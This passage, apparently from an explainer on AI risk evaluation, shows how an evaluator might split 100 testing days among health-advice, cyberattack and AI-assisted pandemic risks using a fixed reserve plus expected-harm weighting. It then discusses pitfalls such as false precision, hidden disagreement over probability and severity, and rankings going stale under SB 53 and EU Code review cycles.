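An evaluator with more than a week can divide the time among domains instead of choosing one. Suppose the evaluator has 100 days and reserves 20 for C, the domain with the worst plausible outcome. The evaluator then divides the other 80 in proportion to expected deaths, which are 500 for A, 100 for B and 200 for C.

| Domain | Reserved days | Days by expected harm | Total | Total if C is ten times likelier | Total if C is ten times less likely |
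|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bad health advice | 0 | 50 | 50 | 15.5 | 64.5 |
| B: cyberattack | 0 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| C: AI-assisted pandemic | 20 | 20 | 40 | 81.5 | 22.5 |

Without the reserve, C would get 25 days at the original probability and about 3 if a pandemic were a tenth as likely. The reserve guarantees serious testing for pandemic risk even if the probability estimate is far too low, and the evaluator still allocates most of the testing time according to expected harm. If C's danger turned out to be negligible, the evaluator would have wasted at least 20 days.

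Dividing time in proportion to expected harm makes sense if testing has diminishing returns, for example if each doubling of the days spent on a domain prevents the same share of its deaths. If every day were as useful as the one before, all 80 unreserved days should go to A.

There is no formula for the size of the reserve that everyone would accept. A reserve of 68 days would give C the same 76% share it gets under minimax regret. The evaluator should choose the size before calculating the split, and decide at the same time what to do if two domains qualify. For instance, if loss of control could also cause extinction, it could share the reserve with C.

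### Where combined rankings go wrong

False precision is a common failure. The split gives C 40 days, but a tenfold error in its probability could change that to 22.5 or 81.5, so 40 is only a starting point. Using words instead doesn't solve the problem, because two developers could both call a risk "unlikely" under the EU Code when one means 10% and the other 1 in 10,000. A range of numbers shows the uncertainty better than a word or a single figure.

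A single score can also hide disagreements about probability and severity. Suppose one expert gives C a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 20 million people, while another gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 200,000. Both get 200 expected deaths, but their probability and severity estimates each differ a hundredfold. If a severity filter required a million deaths, C would pass on the first expert's figures and fail on the second's. The evaluator should therefore publish the probability and severity estimates beside the score, so that readers can see what the experts disagree about.

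Rankings also go out of date. SB 53 requires large developers to review their safety policies at least once a year. The EU Code requires signatories to do so every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think a policy is no longer adequate, for example because a model has gained new abilities. A year can be too long, since AI matched top virologists on a troubleshooting test years before most forecasters expected.

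An evaluator can prepare for this by listing, alongside the ranking, the findings that would change it. In the example, the list would include a higher estimate of C's chance and a new safeguard that cut A's deaths below 200 a year, since either could put C first on expected harm.
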